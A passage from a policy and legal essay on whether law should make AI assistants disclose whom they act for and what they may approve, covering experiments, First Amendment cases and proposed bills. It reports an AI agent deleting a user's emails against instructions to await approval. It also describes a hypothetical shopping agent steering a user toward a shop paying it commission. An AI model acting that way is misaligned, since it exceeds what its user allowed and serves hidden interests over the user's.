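Developers have since released newer models, which may do better, but an operator can't rely on a model's good record as a plain assistant. Northgate should add an explicit instruction about AI status to Sophie's system prompt and then test the finished system with questions in callers' own words, including vague ones. It should also test Sophie by voice, since the speech models did worse in *RealityTest*.

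The audits mostly do not examine role. Gausen and colleagues exclude questions about it because an AI can truthfully say it is a maths tutor. That is reasonable for a tutor, but someone should check an AI's claim to be a nurse.

### An experiment on principal and authority

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people benefit from learning whom an AI acts for or what it has the power to decide. The e-book experiment tested labels on sponsored products, but the chatbot did not say whom it represented. In the British experiment, every group learned that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the researchers could not measure the effect of that disclosure.

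An experiment could use an insurance assistant like Sophie. Participants would play policyholders and receive a small real payment that depended on their decisions. The assistant would approve an $800 scan and a $1,400 scan in advance but, as at Northgate, its approval would be final only up to $1,000. Participants could have each scan at once or pay a small fee to wait for written confirmation. The best choice would be to have the $800 scan at once and wait for confirmation of the $1,400 one.

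The assistant would also recommend one of two ways to file each claim. For some claims its recommendation would be best for the participant, and for others it would save the insurer money at the participant's expense.

The researchers would randomly decide whether each participant heard each of these statements:

- "I'm an AI."
- "I act for the insurer and apply its rules on costs."
- "I can approve claims up to $1,000. A human reviewer decides larger ones."

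This gives eight groups, from people who hear none of the statements to people who hear all three. Afterwards, participants would say which statements they remembered, who decides a $1,400 claim, and whose interests the assistant serves. Their answers would measure whether they noticed and understood the statements, and their choices would measure reliance.

The statement about authority would succeed only if more people made the right choice on both scans. If it made them wait for confirmation of the $800 scan as well, it would have made them more suspicious without improving their judgment. Similarly, the statement about the principal should make people reject recommendations that favour the insurer while still accepting the good ones.

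With about 800 participants, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a statement that raised the share of people who got both scans right from 50% to 60%. They would need roughly four times as many to detect an equally large interaction, for example if the statement about authority worked better once people knew they were talking to an AI. Calling the same participants back every week for two months would show whether they stopped paying attention to the statements.

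## Should the law require disclosure of role and authority?

Sophie's caller can learn from the first sentence of the call that Sophie is an AI, and still not know that a human reviewer decides claims over $1,000. The argument for a law that would tell her has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People decide how far to rely on a speaker partly by the capacity it acts in.
2. Knowing that a speaker is an AI does not tell them its role, principal or authority.
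3. The operator knows these facts and can state them cheaply.
4. People would understand the statement and use it.
5. The law should therefore require the operator to make it.

The premises hold only for some facts about some AI systems, so they support a duty to disclose an approval limit or a hidden commission much better than a duty to disclose everything at the start of each conversation.

### What people rely on and what they can infer

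The legal doctrine of apparent authority and the Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on endorsements are already based on the assumption that a speaker's capacity affects how far people rely on the speaker. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), notes that the guidelines call for disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement.

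One objection is that people use such information badly, as the players in the 2019 cooperation game did when they distrusted bots. This is a good reason to avoid statements that only make people suspicious. The objection is weaker against "a reviewer has to confirm this", because the caller learns from it that she should wait before spending money.

Critics can also argue that context already tells people most of what they need to know. Someone who calls the number on her insurance card knows who the assistant works for, so telling her would waste her time. In customer service, that is usually true. But context reveals less about an assistant's authority, because two assistants on the same line can have different limits. And Leo could not have worked out from his screen that Alder was paying Fetchwell a commission.

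When a user's AI agent contacts a business, the business can mistake it for the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that this happens because an agent currently presents the credentials its user shared with it. The business then cannot refuse requests that go beyond what the user authorised. A sensible disclosure duty would therefore cover only the facts that the other side cannot readily infer.

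### What operators know

An operator may not know what its AI will do. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, a security researcher at Meta reported in February 2026 that her AI agent had deleted emails from her inbox, even though she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. A notice saying that the agent deleted nothing without her approval would have been false.

However, authority means what the operator permits the AI to do, not what the AI will do. Northgate knows the $1,000 limit because it set it. The researcher's experience is a better argument for backing the notice with software that enforces the limit and holding the operator to what the notice states.

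A company that offers a general shopping agent is in a different position, because its users set the limits. Fetchwell has Leo's $900 limit only because he typed it in. As with Anna Keller's credential, his agent should confirm that it may make this purchase but keep the maximum private.

Roles can also change within a conversation. If Sophie opens by saying that it handles claims and later offers the caller dental cover, the opening statement becomes misleading. Northgate can correct this because it decides when Sophie may sell, and its software can add a standard disclosure at that point. A general assistant that moves from a recipe to a tax question to a mattress has no role worth announcing, but a user about to buy the mattress still needs to know if its maker paid for the recommendation.

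### Whether people would use the notice

The weakest premise is that people can use what is disclosed to them. AI labels barely reduced persuasion in the recent experiments, and labels on sponsored books had an uncertain effect. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if consumers have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and can choose another option if they dislike what they learn. But Sophie's caller can't take her claim to another insurer, and someone who uses a shopping agent may never see the offers it rejected.

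A statement about authority avoids part of this problem, because the caller only has to wait for a letter, not judge Sophie's reasoning or find a new insurer. In the British experiment, a notice about a chatbot's aim halved the chatbot's persuasive effect, which suggests that people respond to some notices more than others. But no published experiment has tested a statement of authority, so a legislature that required such statements now would be guessing about their effect.

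### Secrecy, privacy and fraud

Human agents may often keep their principals secret, and it seems unfair to deny AI users the same privilege. But a seller can sue a human agent who conceals the principal, and nobody can sue software. A law could let AI users stay anonymous if someone who can be sued accepts liability. For example, Fetchwell's agent could withhold a buyer's name if Fetchwell agreed to be liable on the contract.

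Naming a principal can also expose a private person, such as a woman who uses an agent to look for a flat after leaving a violent partner. The pseudonymous identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose would reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that people who use no agent may then have to prove that they are not AI.

CyberScoop reports that a draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would require companies to link each AI agent to its human operator's identity. The effect on privacy would depend on who could see the link. For example, a landlord dealing with a woman's agent would learn far less by confirming that the link exists than by receiving her name.

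A duty to disclose would do little against fraud, and its supporters should not promise otherwise. Honest companies would pay for the notices, while criminals would ignore the rule or, worse, imitate the notices. Once people expect an AI to state its powers, "I act for your bank and can refund up to $500" becomes a more convincing lie. The duty is meant to correct mistakes that honest businesses cause. Northgate is honest, but its caller could still owe a hospital $1,400 because she misunderstood what Sophie could approve.

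Even if all four premises are true, they do not by themselves justify a legal duty, because businesses might disclose the facts without one. Northgate has some reason to state Sophie's limit, since doing so also protects Northgate. Fetchwell has a reason to stay silent, because it earns a commission when Leo buys from Alder. The case for a legal duty is strongest where disclosure would cost the operator money.

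### How far American legislatures may go

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. American courts normally uphold a law that dictates the content of speech only if the government proves that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Commercial disclosures can qualify for a much easier test, set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

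Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but it did not mention that they might still owe the costs of the lawsuit, which lawyers distinguish from fees. Ohio disciplined him for leaving this out. The Court upheld that part of the discipline but rejected Ohio's attempts to punish him for the advertisement's picture and its accurate legal advice.

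The Court reasoned that a disclosure rule intrudes much less on an advertiser than a ban does. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The state does not have to choose the least restrictive method or solve the whole problem at once. It also does not need a survey to prove that people are misled if the risk of deception is self-evident.

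Sophie's "I can approve that" closely resembles Zauderer's promise. Each may be narrowly accurate, but each leaves out a fact that an ordinary listener would not think to ask about. This test would probably allow a rule that an AI which offers to approve something must also state who makes the final decision. But *Zauderer* concerned advertising, and Northgate could argue that a call about an existing claim is not advertising.

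#### The pregnancy centre notices

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) shows legislators that disclosure requirements can be vulnerable to legal challenge. California had required notices at pregnancy centres, including centres that oppose abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell clients about state programmes that offered abortion and other services. Unlicensed centres had to state that they had no medical licence and no licensed medical provider on hand. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the centres were likely to win their challenge to both notices.

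The notice for licensed clinics did not qualify for the *Zauderer* test because it described the state's services, not the clinic's own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The notice for unlicensed centres is closer to a notice of capacity, since it told clients what the speaker was not qualified to do. The Court found that it would fail even under the *Zauderer* test, for several reasons:

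- California had no evidence that women mistook the centres for licensed clinics, so the harm was "purely hypothetical".
- The state dictated the exact wording, whatever the centre itself told clients.
- The rule covered centres that mainly offered pregnancy services but not a shop across the street that sold contraceptives, although clients were just as likely to think the shop had a licence.
- The notice could drown out the centre's own message. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed 29 more words, in as many as 13 languages.

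The Court left open whether a notice supported by better evidence, or one that imposed a lighter burden, would be lawful. It also said it was not questioning purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, thought this assurance too vague to prevent lawsuits against ordinary consumer protection rules.

A legislature that wants Sophie to state its authority should therefore collect evidence that callers misunderstand that authority, let Northgate choose its own words, and cover every business whose AI creates the same misunderstanding. California's AB 1609 does not meet the last condition, because it exempts a hospital's billing bot but not an insurer's claims bot. *Zauderer* allows states to address a problem piecemeal, but *NIFLA* makes it risky to single out some speakers without a good reason.

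The wording of a disclosure also affects how easily it can be challenged. "I can approve claims up to $1,000" is plainly factual, but "I'm not on your side" is debatable because an insurer owes duties to its policyholders. "I apply Northgate's rules on costs" gives the caller much the same information and is harder to challenge.

#### Recent cases on compelled notices

Lower courts have applied the *Zauderer* test inconsistently, partly because the Supreme Court has never defined "purely factual" or "uncontroversial". *Zauderer and Compelled Editorial Transparency* (Goldman, 2023) argues that the test should not cover laws that make internet services explain their editorial decisions about other people's content. On that view, a duty on Fetchwell to explain how it ranks dishwashers would be easier to challenge than a duty to disclose Alder's commission.

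Courts have not always accepted such arguments. Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge upheld a New York law requiring social media companies to reveal details of their content moderation policies.

Warnings that express a government's opinion are more vulnerable to legal challenge. On 13 November 2026, the technology trade group NetChoice sued to block another New York law, which requires social media sites to display mental health warnings. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of making websites speak for it. A court has already blocked a similar Colorado measure, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A statement of what Sophie may approve resembles a company's description of its own policies much more than it resembles a mental health warning.

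### Is a chatbot's output speech?

These limits apply only to speech, and an American court has declined to assume that a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, a Character.AI user, died by suicide in 2024. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred all of her claims.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) rejected this argument for the time being in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. It accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller had relied on the rights of customers too young to buy beer under Oklahoma law. But the company had to show that the output was speech. It had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Constitution protects, without explaining which similarities mattered.

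The court turned to Justice Barrett's 2024 opinion, in which she asked whether a human still makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to a language model. The court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. It added in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights of its own.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suspects that the company's lawyers took the phrase "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later. They asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE, a free speech organisation, supported their request. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* compares AI output to expression that people create with any other tool, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) stresses how widely people use AI to communicate and find information.

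The case ended without a ruling from an appeal court. In January, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several suits. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The same dispute has since arisen elsewhere. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a claim that ChatGPT helped a man plan a shooting at Florida State University.

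Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) sets out both sides of the debate over whether the constitution protects chatbot output. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that without this protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families suing Character.AI, replied that a chatbot's output does not communicate any person's thoughts. The law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out that even some speech, such as threats, is not protected.

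Whether Sophie's output counts as speech matters more for bans on what an AI may say than for required notices. If it is not speech, a state can more easily forbid Sophie to claim a nursing licence. But a required notice makes Northgate, a company with free speech rights, deliver a message that the legislature chose. Northgate could challenge that under *NIFLA* whether or not Sophie's other sentences count as speech. A ruling that Sophie's output is speech would not give Northgate a right to mislead its customers.

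### Four ways to design the rule

Suppose a caller asks Northgate whether her policy will cover an upcoming $1,400 knee scan. A legislature could protect her by requiring notice of Sophie's role and authority at the start of the call, a truthful answer if the caller asks about them, or notice before any commitment. It could instead require no notice and make Northgate honour whatever Sophie tells her.

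#### A notice at the start

Sophie would open every call by saying, "I'm Sophie, an AI claims assistant. I act for Northgate and apply its rules on costs. I can approve claims up to $1,000. A human reviewer decides larger ones."

This notice takes about 12 seconds to say. If Northgate receives a million calls a year, its customers, including those who only want to change their address, will spend more than 3,300 hours listening to it. The caller with the scan may have forgotten the limit by the time it matters. The notice would correct the impression that Sophie is a medical adviser, but it would not cover a later switch to selling dental insurance.

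#### A truthful answer on request

Northgate would have to volunteer only that Sophie is an AI. If the caller asked whether the scan was definitely approved, Sophie would have to answer, "Not yet. I can only approve claims up to $1,000, and yours is $1,400. A human reviewer will decide." If the caller asked whose side Sophie was on, it could reply, "I work for Northgate and apply its rules. I can't give you independent advice."

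This design places no burden on other callers and works even if the conversation changes direction. But it relies on the caller to suspect a problem, and most people who hear "I can approve that" have no reason to ask a follow-up question. The duty would also have to cover ordinary questions such as "So I can go ahead?", because few people will ask about the scope of an AI's authority.

#### A notice before any commitment

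Here Sophie would have to tell the caller, before giving an assurance or before the caller acted on one: "This isn't approved yet. Your scan costs more than I can approve, so a human reviewer has to decide and may refuse. Please wait for our letter before you book." If it then brought up dental cover, it would have to add before any sale: "This policy comes from another company, which pays Northgate if you buy it."

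The caller hears the fact when she can use it. If a tenth of Northgate's calls needed a 12-second notice, customers would spend about 330 hours a year listening to it, a tenth of the time the opening notice takes.

A commitment is hard to define. Approvals and purchases clearly count, but a caller also commits herself if she gives up her claim because Sophie tells her that the policy excludes her scan. She needs to hear that a human can review that answer. If the rule covered every trivial choice, though, people would learn to ignore the notices. A legislature could set a minimum amount for purchases and cover any decision to refuse or abandon a claim.

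#### No notice but full liability

Under this design, Northgate would have to pay for the scan if Sophie approved it, even if the approval exceeded Sophie's internal limit. The caller would not have to prove negligence, which makes the rule stricter than the reasoning in *Moffatt*. Northgate would have a strong incentive to test Sophie and might state the limit voluntarily.

It might also make Sophie useless, because an insurer that has to honour every assurance could tell its AI never to give one, leaving callers to wait for a human to answer simple questions. The law would have to stop Northgate from avoiding liability with a general disclaimer while still letting it state a specific limit. Liability for assurances would not have helped Leo, either, because Fetchwell bought the dishwasher he wanted within his budget and broke no promise about the price.

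| The customer's mistake | Notice at the start | Answer on request | Notice before commitment | Liability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating Sophie's $1,400 approval as final | Prevents it if she remembers the limit | Prevents it only if she asks | Prevents it if she heeds the notice | Northgate pays |
| Thinking that Sophie weighs her medical needs | Probably prevents it | Prevents it only if she asks | Prevents it only if the notice also states Sophie's role | Helps only if Sophie gave a false assurance |
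| Not realising that Sophie earns Northgate a commission on dental cover | Does not prevent it | Prevents it only if she asks | Prevents it before she buys | Little help |
| Believing Sophie's wrong account of the policy | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it, since Sophie may repeat the error | Prevents it only if she waits for written confirmation | Northgate pays |

Requiring an AI to disclose its authority before a commitment prevents the most damaging mistakes and takes the least listening time. A duty to answer questions truthfully adds little burden and covers facts that only some callers want. Neither rule protects a caller when the AI is wrong about the policy, so liability has to cover those errors. Stating the AI's authority at the start of the call adds little to these rules, although the AI still needs to identify itself then.

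### Who has proposed such duties

American lawmakers have proposed bills that would use several of these techniques, mostly to protect users of shopping assistants and other agents. None of the bills described here would clearly require Sophie to state its limit.

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Seth Magaziner, comes closest to requiring AI systems to disclose whose interests they serve. AI services with more than 50,000 monthly users would have to disclose that a commercial arrangement had influenced an answer, even if the influence was to leave out a brand. The disclosure would have to come with or before the answer. Users could also ask whether any answer they had received was subject to such an arrangement. The bill is evidently meant to stop businesses from telling an AI to deny these arrangements, or to deny being an AI, when someone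 asks directly.

If Fetchwell were large enough, it would have to tell Leo about its arrangement with Alder before he bought the dishwasher, though not that Harbour charged $60 less. Leo could sue for up to $1,000 per violation, which would make a $60 loss worth pursuing.

The wording may be too broad because it also covers any answer an AI generates from a system prompt "provided or funded by a third party" under a commercial arrangement. Callwell built Penny for Penrose Bank, so Penny might have to attach a notice to every answer about opening hours, even though the notice would contain nothing customers need to know.

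Senator Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would regulate conduct more than disclosure. It covers agents that act for users on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The companies behind the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, and users could not waive this protection by accepting terms of service. A line about partner commissions would therefore not excuse Fetchwell for choosing the more expensive shop.

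The draft would also make agents keep records of their actions and show them to users on request. Sen. Warner's office (2026) says another aim is to make clear to websites that an agent has valid authorisation. A small hotel that received an email from Anna Keller's agent would gain little, because the draft deals with large platforms.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the draft also does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. After an unauthorised $1,100 order from Leo's agent, Harbour could know whose agent placed it and still not know who must bear the loss.

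Genasci Smith and colleagues want to go further and make developers and deployers owe users a duty of loyalty, starting in fields such as healthcare and finance. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties, refrain from steering users towards their own products, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. The best argument in their brief is that users can't see when an AI agent is disloyal, and the disloyalty usually harms each of them only a little, so few will ever sue. They therefore also want regulators to receive reports of serious incidents, and businesses to be able to verify who an agent's user and deployer are and what it is authorised to do.

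The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, relies on liability instead. Bloomberg Government reports that it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers.

### The case against

Most opponents object to compelled speech or government control of AI output in general, rather than to requiring an AI to state its authority. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to California's AB 410 on such grounds. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government decide what an AI may say.

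These critics raise a serious concern about power. An official who can choose which facts an AI must disclose may require a neutral sentence now and want a political one later. NetChoice is suing over a law that, in its view, has already moved from neutral disclosures to political ones. The critics can also argue that existing law punishes businesses that mislead customers, so a new notice would mainly burden businesses that don't.

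Supporters can answer that existing law usually takes effect after the money is gone, and only if the customer discovers what happened. They can answer the objection about power by proposing a narrower requirement, under which operators disclose facts about their own business in their own words, such as "Alder pays Fetchwell 8%" or "a human reviewer decides this claim." A requirement to announce that "AI may not act in your best interests" would be open to the critics' objection, and the announcement would not have told Leo which shop was paying.
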